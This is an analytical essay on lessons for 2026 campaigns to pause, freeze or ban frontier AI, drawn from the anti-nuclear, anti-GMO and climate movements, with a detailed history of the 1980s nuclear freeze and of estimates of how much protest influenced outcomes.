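# Lessons for AI activism from anti-nuclear, climate and anti-GMO movements

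## The movements being compared and the AI campaigns that borrow from them

Since 2023 a growing number of groups have campaigned to slow, pause or ban development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of their organizers borrow language and tactics from older movements against nuclear weapons, nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, fossil fuels and autonomous weapons, and some worked in those movements first. A few of the older campaigns won treaties or government policy changes, most won less than they asked for, and some did harm that people still argue about.

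### Eight earlier movements

The campaign against nuclear testing grew out of a March 1954 test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, where an American hydrogen bomb exploded with far more force than its designers expected. Fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Petitions spread through Japan, and by 1958 campaigners elsewhere had formed national organizations, notably the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in the United States and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain. They wanted all test explosions to end. The American, Soviet and British governments stopped testing voluntarily in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 and the others followed. In August 1963 the three signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but underground tests continued for decades.

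Opposition to nuclear power began in the 1970s as separate local campaigns, such as the one at Wyhl in West Germany, where protesters occupied the building site in 1975, and the one at Seabrook in New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400 people in 1977. Some groups wanted to stop one plant, while others opposed all nuclear power. The accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979) and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) brought in many more people. Austria built a plant but, after a referendum in 1978, never switched it on. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France kept most of its fleet. American utilities cancelled scores of orders, though rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand were major reasons.

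Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, started the nuclear freeze campaign in 1980 with a short public call for the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Cuts to existing arsenals would come later. In June 1982 about a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. Neither government adopted the freeze, and the campaign had faded as a separate movement by about 1987, when it merged with SANE. In December 1987 the two governments signed a treaty to scrap one class of missiles.

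The first American GM soybeans reached European ports in 1996, and European opposition to GM crops peaked between then and 1999. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, consumer groups and some farmers' unions wanted labels on GM food and a stop to new approvals. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. From late 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops, a *de facto* moratorium that no law required. European farmers still grow very little GM produce.

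A group of non-governmental organizations, including Human Rights Watch, formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012. They wanted a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control, adopted before armies came to depend on them. Governments have discussed the subject at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but have not adopted a treaty.

Fossil fuel divestment started at a few American colleges at about the same time, and the writer Bill McKibben took it on a national tour in late 2012 with the climate group 350.org. Campaigners demanded that universities, churches and pension funds sell their shares in coal, oil and gas companies. More than 1,500 institutions have since promised to do this in some form. Campaigners often quote totals in the tens of trillions of dollars, but those figures count everything the institutions own, and the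 shares they sold are a small part of that.

Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in 2018. Its members wanted the government to declare a climate emergency, cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025, and hand climate policy to a citizens' assembly, a body of randomly chosen members of the public. In April 2019 they blocked parts of central London for over a week, and police arrested more than a thousand people. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on May 1, and in June Parliament set a net-zero target for 2050, 25 years later than the protesters wanted. A citizens' assembly met in 2020, but it could only give advice.

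When Just Stop Oil appeared in 2022, it had a much narrower demand, that Britain issue no new oil and gas licenses. Its members blocked roads and fuel depots, and two of them threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. Courts sent several members to prison for years. The Labour Party, which won the 2024 election, had promised to issue no new exploration licenses. In March 2025 the group declared that it had won and announced an end to its protests. It is unclear how much the protests influenced Labour's promise.

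The eight differ a good deal in who had the power to say yes.

| Movement | Demand | Who could grant it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1954–1963 | End all nuclear tests | Three governments | Treaty covering all but underground tests |
| Nuclear power, from the 1970s | Stop or close reactors | Governments, regulators, utilities | Phase-out in some countries, little change in others |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–c. 1987 | Halt testing, production and deployment on both sides | Two governments together | No freeze; a missile treaty in 1987 |
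| GM crops in Europe, peak 1996–1999 | Labels, no new approvals | EU governments; supermarkets | About six years without approvals |
| Killer robots, from 2012 | Treaty against autonomous weapons | Many governments together | Talks, no treaty |
| Divestment, from c. 2012 | Sell fossil fuel shares | Trustees of each institution | Many pledges |
| Extinction Rebellion, 2018 | Net zero by 2025, citizens' assembly | British government | Emergency declared, target of 2050 |
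| Just Stop Oil, 2022–2025 | No new oil and gas licenses | British government | Government policy against new exploration licenses |

For AI the answer depends on what exactly the campaigners want to stop, and that takes a short account of what the companies do.

### What a pause, a freeze or a ban would stop

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models. Their engineers first train a model by running large amounts of text and other data through many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, until it can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. They then test the model and adjust its behavior. The company uses the finished model internally, sells access to it, or both. Serving customers takes plenty of chips and electricity but no new training. By then, the company is usually working on its next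 model.

A *moratorium* is a temporary halt to an activity, whether by law, by agreement or by choice. AI campaigners normally use *pause* to mean a moratorium on training more capable models, which would still let people use the chatbots they already have. The best-known proposal is an open letter of March 2023, whose signatories called on every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs did not do so quickly. Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) put that passage into a draft bill.

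A *freeze* is a pause in which all sides stop at the same time. Like a pause, it leaves existing systems in place, but unlike a pause, one company can't carry it out alone. By that definition, the 2023 letter was really a call for a freeze, because it was addressed to all the labs. Organizers in 2026 also mix the two terms. An invitation to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), describes a "Freeze AI Walkout" to demand that development be "paused" until there is a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. Students in Boston wanted a national freeze, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Taken literally, that would bind American companies but not Chinese ones.

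A *ban* has no end date. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty." The bill made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

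The ban's reach depends on the definition of superintelligence, and the sponsors have published two. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence." A lawyer could argue that some models already on sale meet the first definition because they match people across a broad range of tasks. If that argument succeeded, the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of those models, whereas a freeze would leave them alone.

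Other campaigns use "moratorium" to mean something narrower. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building AI data centers, to buy time for federal rules, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. That would limit how many chips the companies could run in future, but they could still train models in their existing data centers. A New York coalition wants a moratorium on AI in the city's schools, which would not restrict training.

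### AI campaigns from 2023 to December 2026

For years, most people who feared an AI catastrophe worked on the problem in labs' safety teams, think tanks or government. PauseAI, founded in 2023 to call for a pause in frontier development, was an early attempt at street protest and drew small crowds. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, by the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes the explanation given by Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India tried hunger strikes, an old tactic that climate protesters had also used. They targeted the companies rather than governments. On December 2, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported on a 22-year-old in the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

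Broader coalitions formed in 2026. Early in the year, a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google drew about 300 people at its peak, and the organizers claimed 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, had helped set up Pull the Plug, one of the two groups behind the march, a few months before. Like Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug calls for citizens' assemblies, but its central demand is that they be legally binding and decide how companies develop AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* notes that such assemblies have rarely made much headway in other movements. In the United States, a declaration issued the same month as the march or soon after brought together Steve Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups, as Dawn reported in *Left, right and faithful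 unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

The largest coordinated AI protest so far, at least by number of places, was the walkout of October 20, 2026. Its organizer was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that several climate activists, civil rights leaders and national union leaders launched in August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, with about two dozen people at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Dozens rallied on the steps of the Massachusetts State House in Boston, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (2026), and dozens more at the State University of New York's Purchase campus, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026).

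No national head count seems to exist. If 50 sites drew 25 to 60 people each, the total would be 1,250 to 3,000. That is a guess from three sites, and one big crowd in New York or Los Angeles would make it too low. The walkout showed that Irreplaceable could find local organizers in many places within about two months, but the crowds were small and it was nowhere near a mass protest.

The people who turned up also had very different worries. PauseAI's volunteers usually worry about human extinction. Laiba Rehman, a British astrophysics student who put a degree on hold to campaign, thinks it could come within two years, as Huck reported in *The people fighting back against an AI future*. At Purchase, a student about to graduate talked about AI taking entry-level coding jobs, and others about classmates who can no longer write an essay. One sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data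 Centers". In Boston, the president of the state's largest teachers' union spoke about schools.

Each of these worries has campaigns of its own. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, has an AI initiative about workers' rights and has not made extinction its subject. The New York schools coalition brought about 50 people to Google's offices in November, by the count of Pak (2026), in *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools*. (Its web page sits on the site of a climate group, Climate Families NYC.)

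The differences matter because the remedies don't overlap much. A freeze on frontier training would leave existing models on sale, so it would do little for a graduate whose first job one of those models can do. Keeping AI out of classrooms does nothing about a system that its makers cannot control. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate campaigners can manage with many factions because they share one overall goal, to slow and reverse warming. Rogers was unsure whether the AI groups could ever agree on one. The writer Anton Leicht doubts that they should try, and expects a broad movement to end up supporting misguided proposals.

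Irreplaceable asks for "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". The say and the stake are about democracy and the economy, and only the slowdown is about existential risk. Its partners include the Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race, a protest group focused on the labs. The walkout's banner was "Freeze AI Now", but Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for building a base in 2026, agreeing a shared federal agenda with its allies in 2027, and getting binding rules enacted by January 1, 2030. Someone who shares Rehman's two-year estimate would find that far too late.

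The group also openly compares its campaign with the past. Irreplaceable's sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, describes the Central Park rally of June 12, 1982, and claims that afterward "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". It also says "They walked out in 1982", which is wrong, because June 12 was a Saturday and people came for a march and a rally. More importantly, the page omits the five years between that rally and the missile treaty, during which, among other things, the Soviet Union got a new leader.

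## Testing whether a past movement is a fair comparison

Irreplaceable's account of 1982 rests on a single case, and the missile treaty might have come without the rally. Even if the rally helped, a dispute between two governments over missiles may have little in common with one over AI. A more careful comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose cases without regard to how they ended, so that failures get in too.
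2. Write down the conditions each movement faced, such as who built the technology, who profited from it, and whether a rival country was building it as well.
3. Estimate how likely the outcome was with the protests, and how likely it was without them.
4. Check which of the conditions hold for AI, and give most weight to the cases that share them.

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, did most of this for six technologies during a summer research project. (Charlie Harrison had joined several AI protests, and discloses it.)

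### What drives a technology, and why people want to stop it

Half of the framework covers the forces behind a technology: who develops it, what it is worth to science, companies and competing governments, how hard its makers can lobby, and what citizens would lose without it. The other half covers the motives for restraint: whether the technology does harm now or might later, whether the harm could be catastrophic, whether some event has already shown the danger, and how much the public benefits from the technology. Harrison then graded each case as a close, medium or poor fit to AI on every point.

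A past movement can closely resemble AI activism in one respect and differ sharply in another. SCoPEx was a Harvard project to test equipment for spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a technique that might one day cool the planet. Its opponents feared an uncertain future catastrophe, much as AI protesters do. But the developer was a university, and universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have invested billions in a product. Harrison concluded that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still did most of the research.

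The estimates, in percentage points, run from very large to almost nothing.

| Outcome | Influence of protest | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 | One government |
| Cancelling SCoPEx | 30–60 | One university |
| Europe's GM moratorium | 30–50 | EU governments |
| Reagan's move toward arms control | 20–40 | One government |
| Cancelling SPICE, a British test similar to SCoPEx | 10–30 | One research team |
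| Germany's nuclear exit | 10–30 | One government |
| National bans on CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, 1970s | 5–25 | Each government alone |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 | One government, under foreign pressure |
| Arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 | Two governments |
| Sweden dropping its nuclear weapons program | 1–15 | One government |
| Stricter world rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 | Many governments |

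The four lowest ranges all concern nuclear weapons or an international agreement. Where the table has both a national and an international result for the same campaign, the international one is lower. If the numbers are reliable, this is discouraging for anyone who wants a worldwide AI freeze.

### What the percentages mean

*Counterfactual influence* is the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. Suppose Europe had a 70 percent chance of adopting its moratorium on GM approvals with the protests and a 30 percent chance without them. Their influence would then be 40 percentage points, the middle of Harrison's range. This doesn't mean that the protesters were responsible for 40 percent of the outcome, or that the next campaign has a 40 percent chance of winning.

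Harrison originally used a different formula, 100 percent minus the probability without protests. Jobst Heitzig objected in the comments that an event can happen without being certain, so the formula overstated the influence of protest by an unknown amount. In the example above, it would give 70 points instead of 40. Harrison corrected the definition but did not say whether the ranges had changed.

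The estimate of a movement's influence also depends on the deadline. Harrison thinks that Extinction Rebellion brought Britain's 2050 net-zero target forward by one to three years. If so, the protests may have greatly raised the chance of a target by 2019 while hardly changing the chance of one by 2023. An influence of 40 to 70 percentage points is believable only for the earlier date. An AI campaigner who thinks a few years could decide everything will care about that difference, even if a historian of climate policy might not.

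All of this rests on very little research. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case, apart from GM crops, which got 70 to 80 hours and a survey of six historians. This shows in two errors in the post, which dates the open letter against SCoPEx to February 2022, a year late, and describes Reagan as moving toward a "nuclear freeze", which Reagan opposed. Harrison asked readers to point out errors and called the ranges uncertain. They are best read as one informed person's guesses, with more research behind the GM range than the others.

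### Why studying winners inflates the numbers

Suppose there are 100 campaigns, each against a different technology, and that protest never backfires. Each technology has a 30 percent chance of stopping with a campaign against it and a 20 percent chance of stopping without one, because of cost, say, or a change of government. The true effect of protest is then a 10 percentage point increase in the chance that a technology stops.

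Suppose about 30 of 100 campaigns succeed, and in 20 of those the technology would have stopped anyway. A historian who studies only the 30 successes, and judges each one correctly, will find that protest was decisive in 10 of them, or 33 percent. The true figure is 10 percent, because the historian left out the 70 campaigns that failed.

Harrison's sample consists of cases in which a technology was restrained and protest might have contributed. A fairer sample would include failed campaigns too, and compare France with Germany on nuclear power and the United States with Europe on GM crops. French campaigners against reactors and American campaigners against GM crops made many of the same arguments as their German and European counterparts in the same decades, but mostly lost.

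Hindsight creates some bias in the other direction. One commenter on Harrison's post suggested that people forget successful protests because a technology that never arrived looks doomed in retrospect. The Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner that lost its government funding in 1971, may be an example. Environmental groups lobbied hard against it, but its costs were also rising sharply. Harrison agreed about hindsight. Still, this bias seems unlikely to cancel out the effect of deliberately searching for successes.

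### Do general-purpose technologies always spread?

Some people think the search for precedents is hopeless. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft AI, warns in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) that inventors quickly lose control of what they make. He defines "containment" as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage. *The Coming Wave*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of the same book, places AI in a long line of technologies that started small and then spread everywhere. A technology that spreads through the whole economy and leads to many other inventions, as electricity did, is called a *general-purpose technology*.

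The book's evidence is a list of societies that tried to refuse new technologies or foreign goods and eventually gave in. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China turned away British manufactures. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, but they are extremely hard to build. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, professional historians would find the wave metaphor simplistic.

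Harrison makes two replies. The first is that even if every technology eventually spreads, this can take centuries. This seems right. The Ottoman delay in adopting printing lasted more than 250 years after Gutenberg, and most AI campaigners would welcome a delay of even ten years.

The other reply is that general-purpose technologies are the wrong group to compare AI with. Harrison says individual tinkerers developed electricity and the telephone, whereas a handful of very rich companies are building frontier AI amid a contest between the United States and China. This history is shaky, because armies and defense agencies paid for many early computers and the network that became the internet. But the underlying point holds, because calling a technology "general-purpose" describes its uses, not who could stop it. A few companies that all need the same scarce chips are easier to regulate than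 thousands of workshops. Suleyman seems to accept some of this, since one of the book's ten proposals is to gain time by exploiting choke points in the hardware supply.

Mikhail Samin, another commenter, objected that none of the movements Harrison had chosen faced companies willing to spend "potentially dozens of billions of dollars on lobbying", and that none of the technologies looked uniquely important to a country's competitiveness. Samin thought AI was "more like railroads" and feared that campaigners would copy the GM and anti-nuclear movements and do more harm than good. Harrison replied that what companies could spend is different from what they do spend, and that a 2010 German law extending the lives of reactors had been worth about €73 billion to energy companies. Harrison added that Reagan's security advisers had also resisted arms control, but accepted that AI might be more strategically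 important than the other technologies.

Railways are worth comparing with AI because their opponents had some success. Landowners and canal companies helped defeat the first bill for the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1825, but Parliament passed a second one, with a different route, a year later. After a crash at Armagh killed about 80 people in 1889, Parliament made better brakes and signals compulsory within three months. If AI is like the railways, campaigners can expect short delays, changes of plan and eventually safety rules, but not a halt.

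### The same comparison with 2026 values

Since Harrison wrote in October 2023, several of the values in the comparison have changed so much that the cases no longer correspond in the same way.

The comparison of company sizes is the most outdated judgment in Harrison's post. Harrison valued Anthropic at about $5 billion and noted that individual AI labs had far fewer resources than the big oil companies, which were together worth around $1 trillion. In November 2026, Anthropic finished its first day on the stock market worth $1.8 trillion, 360 times Harrison's figure (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO*, 2026). Monsanto, the main target of the GM protests, was worth about $47 billion in 2023 money.

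Political spending has changed less than one might expect. Harrison's benchmark was the $140 million that biotech companies spent on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003, or about $23 million a year. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026. Their 2026 rate is therefore about $25 million a year, close to the biotech rate before adjusting for inflation. Adding the older technology companies would raise the total a good deal. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. However, companies of that size lobby on many subjects besides AI.

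Election money sets AI apart. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The total is large, but far below Samin's figure of dozens of billions.

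The AI industry's political spending also went to opposing sides. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation, while Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. The two spent $21.3 million for and against one candidate in a New York primary, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The candidate, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, lost to someone who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, the industry's biggest bet on a competitive race failed in South Carolina, and voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). So Harrison's claim that activists can beat a rich industry has held up better than the figures used to support it.

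**Elite allies.** One of Harrison's key reasons for pessimism in 2023, the lack of politicians who wanted a pause, is out of date. Employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the Sanders–Casar bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). On September 12, 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month, company heads asked the United Nations to set controls (ABC News, 2026, *Tech leaders to UN*).

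Harrison had expected AI companies to resist more than the makers of CFCs did, because DuPont could sell a substitute and there is no substitute for a frontier model. The companies' statements endorsing a slowdown are some evidence against that, although a slowdown is easy to endorse before anyone has imposed it. The new allies also don't hold the offices needed to impose one, whereas Green parties were in the French and German cabinets when European governments stopped approving GM crops. Cappelletti thinks the Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

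**Rivalry with China.** Harrison listed rivalry with China as a difference between AI and GM crops, and it is now part of official rhetoric. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", in the same week that Xi Jinping came to Washington. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to an American pause without an international agreement. European governments did not face that objection over GM soybeans, because a country that refused them gave up little military or economic power.

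A fair comparison should account for how fast the technology changes. The GM soybean that Europeans rejected in 1999 was much the same as the one that had arrived in 1996, so campaigners could spend three years arguing about one product. "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the open letter of March 2023, called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Companies have since released several generations of stronger models, and a law with that threshold would now mean withdrawing products that people use every day. By the time a slow campaign against AI wins its original demand, the demand may no longer make sense.

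In 2023, Harrison suggested that GM crops were the closest case to AI because the profits were large and no disaster had occurred. With the 2026 values, GM crops are the closest case only for campaigns that one government can satisfy, such as a state moratorium on data centers. The arms treaties are a closer match for a freeze that has to include China. Harrison's range for those treaties is 5 to 15 points, before any correction for choosing a successful case.

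## Choosing a demand: the nuclear freeze and the AI freeze

AI campaigners took the word "freeze" from Randall Forsberg, but others had proposed halting the arms race before her. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar's history based on the Reagan White House's files, lists several earlier proposals. President Lyndon Johnson suggested a freeze in the 1960s. In 1979 Senator Mark Hatfield proposed that both superpowers stop deploying long-range nuclear weapons. A Quaker group wanted the United States to stop on its own, and another group wanted a three-year moratorium on both nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

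None of these became a mass movement. That may be partly luck, since they didn't have Ronald Reagan to react against. But Forsberg's version was also easier to support, because it covered every kind of nuclear weapon and applied to both countries.

### What Forsberg asked for

In 1979 Forsberg, who was studying arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spoke to a meeting of peace groups that favored a one-sided halt. She advised them to make the halt bilateral, because then "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you" (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*). The groups asked for a written proposal, and she published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980.

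"Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" is four pages long and fairly dry, but its demand fits in one sentence. It calls for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them.

Forsberg deliberately kept the demand simple. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) quotes a passage of the Call in which she argued that most people avoid campaigns against a single weapon because those involve technical arguments and one-sided measures. To oppose a new missile, people had to know how it compared with the Soviet ones, while to support a freeze they only had to believe that both countries had enough weapons. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, Forsberg said that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

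Making the freeze bilateral also answered an old line of attack. In *How to Save the World*, a study of citizen campaigns on nuclear weapons, Meyer points out that governments had fended off earlier peace movements by replacing people's fear of nuclear war with fear of a nuclear-armed enemy. Freeze supporters could reply that American limits would take effect only when Soviet limits did.

The drawback was that American voters could put pressure on only one of the two governments. In the ballot measures that followed, they voted on whether the US government should propose a freeze to the Soviet Union, so the campaign could win every vote and still not get a freeze.

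### From western Massachusetts to Congress

Hardly anyone noticed the Call at first. Randy Kehler, who had spent 22 months in prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, was already collecting signatures for a ballot question on a freeze in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. In November 1980, when Reagan won the presidency, 59 percent of voters in those districts approved it. By Maar's count, the question passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried. This gave organizers elsewhere evidence that Reagan's voters would support a freeze, although three districts in a liberal state are a small sample.

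Many people then joined the freeze campaign in reaction to the new Reagan administration, which began the largest peacetime military buildup in American history. One defense official said that Americans would survive a nuclear war if there were "enough shovels to go around". In a Newsweek poll of March 1982, 60 percent favored a freeze, although 43 percent had never heard of the campaign for one. As Forsberg had hoped, more people supported the demand than knew of the campaign.

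That same month, well over a hundred Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze, and hundreds of city councils and town meetings around the country eventually did the same. The Central Park rally followed in June, during a United Nations session on disarmament. In the fall, nine states held referendums that covered more than a third of the American electorate, and only Arizona voted no. In California, Reagan's home state, the freeze won 52 to 48 percent on the same day that voters elected one of its opponents, Pete Wilson, to the Senate.

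The California campaign spent about $2 million on advertisements, some featuring Hollywood stars. One activist complained that the money had not built a local network that could produce a hundred letters at short notice.

Churches were probably the campaign's most important allies. In November 1982, 276 Catholic bishops met in Washington to debate a pastoral letter that condemned talk of "winnable" nuclear war and backed a halt to new weapons. After pressure from the administration, the next draft changed "halt" to "curb", but the bishops voted to restore "halt" in May 1983. They understood that a government can claim to be curbing an arms race while it builds more weapons. The White House took the letter seriously because Reagan had won the Catholic vote by only one point in 1980. An anonymous memo circulating there recommended using abortion to divide the bishops.

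Winning in Congress was harder. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. By then its supporters had accepted so many changes that it bound nobody and left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. Within weeks Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The resolution failed in the Senate that fall.

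The campaign's supporters had done better a few months earlier, in December 1982, when Congress held up money to build the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the campaign with this result and say it was the first time a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapons program. The votes only delayed the MX, but Congress later capped it at 50 missiles, half of what Reagan wanted. So the campaign's most concrete success in Congress was against a single weapon, the kind of fight Forsberg had wanted to get away from.

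### How the White House fought back

Reagan's staff began planning their response before the big rally. In April 1982 the aide Red Cavaney warned that "totally neutralizing" the movement would be very hard and that insulting its members might be unwise. Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration could not win over freeze supporters unless it adopted the word "freeze".

The White House supported a rival Senate resolution for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels. This sounded stronger than Forsberg's proposal, but it allowed the United States to keep building nuclear weapons until the two sides had negotiated the reductions, which might take many years. The White House also lobbied against the state referendums, and set up a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort" to oppose one of them.

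Other attacks were cruder. The television preacher Jerry Falwell bought newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks", and Reagan said in the fall of 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement. Soviet agents did try to influence it, but the FBI concluded in 1983 that they neither controlled nor dominated it. Reason's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982) argued more convincingly that the government ran the official Soviet peace movement, so nobody could embarrass the Soviet leaders the way American protesters could embarrass Reagan.

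Some critics thought the demand itself was bad strategy. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity", a line that Rothman (2026) recently repeated in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*. Reagan argued that a freeze at existing levels would leave the Soviet Union no reason to negotiate. *The Freeze Debate Heats Up*, an article from the period, added that a freeze would forbid weapons that made war less likely, such as missiles too well protected to destroy in a first strike. Demanding a stop to everything was simple, but it had the real drawback of also blocking safer replacements.

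In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him as "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze supporters. The shield never worked, but it promised frightened people protection without having to trust or bargain with the Soviet Union. Maar thinks the plan did more than anything else to take away the freeze campaign's momentum. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made bargaining look even less attractive. Reagan won 49 states in the 1984 election, and the freeze campaign shrank.

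### Did the freeze lead to the 1987 treaty?

Historians disagree about what led to arms control under Reagan. Maar, Meyer and Wittner think the freeze campaign pushed him toward it. Others, such as Paul Lettow, credit his hatred of nuclear weapons, and many conservatives credit the military buildup.

The White House memos are good evidence that the campaign worried Reagan's staff, and Reagan's language did change. In January 1984 Reagan, who had earlier called the Soviet Union an "evil empire," gave a conciliatory speech in which he imagined a Russian couple, Ivan and Anya, meeting an American one. But the memos are mostly about elections and public relations, and the change in his language doesn't show that he changed his mind about which arms agreements to sign.

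The missile treaty is harder to credit to the American campaign. Its basic terms came from Reagan's "zero option" of November 1981, under which NATO would cancel its planned medium-range missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Reagan made the offer a month after huge demonstrations in Bonn, London and other European cities, and seven months before the New York rally, so if protest produced the offer, it was mainly European protest. Most observers thought the offer was designed for the Soviets to refuse, and the Soviets did refuse it.

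Supporters of the buildup have a strong argument here. NATO began deploying its missiles in late 1983, and the two sides later traded their missiles away. A freeze in 1982 would have stopped that deployment and left hundreds of Soviet missiles in place, and NATO would have had no similar missiles to trade for them. Forsberg would have answered that cuts came next, but a freeze did not guarantee them. On the other hand, the Soviet negotiators walked out when the NATO missiles arrived, and the talks that led to the treaty made real progress only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

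Meyer gives a longer chain of causes, in which protest made Reagan return to arms control, and this gave Gorbachev room for reform at home. This is plausible, but it depends on a Soviet leader whom no American campaigner could have predicted. Meyer also warns that officials rarely admit giving in to protesters, so their memoirs will understate the effect. That is fair, but it makes the claim hard to disprove. The campaign probably did a lot to change Reagan's tone and a little to bring about the treaty, which roughly matches Harrison's estimates.

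### "Freeze AI" as a demand

In September 2026, Lovely urged AI campaigners to learn from the nuclear freeze and praised the simplicity, ambition and bilateral terms of Forsberg's plan. On November 30, Semafor reported on a new campaign to freeze AI development. Rothman replied in National Review the next day that the campaign's supporters were dogmatic and had picked a poor example to follow.

Religious leaders are also involved again. In July, at the Vatican, they joined Nobel laureates and scientists in urging governments to halt both the nuclear and the AI arms races (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin 2026, *AI for peace*). The American bishops went further in the 1980s by arguing over their letter for more than two years and then taking it to their own parishes.

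Judging by the nuclear campaign, a good demand is easy to understand, applies to rivals too, is hard to satisfy with a token gesture, and lets outsiders check that everyone complies. "Freeze AI" does worse than Forsberg's demand on most of these criteria.

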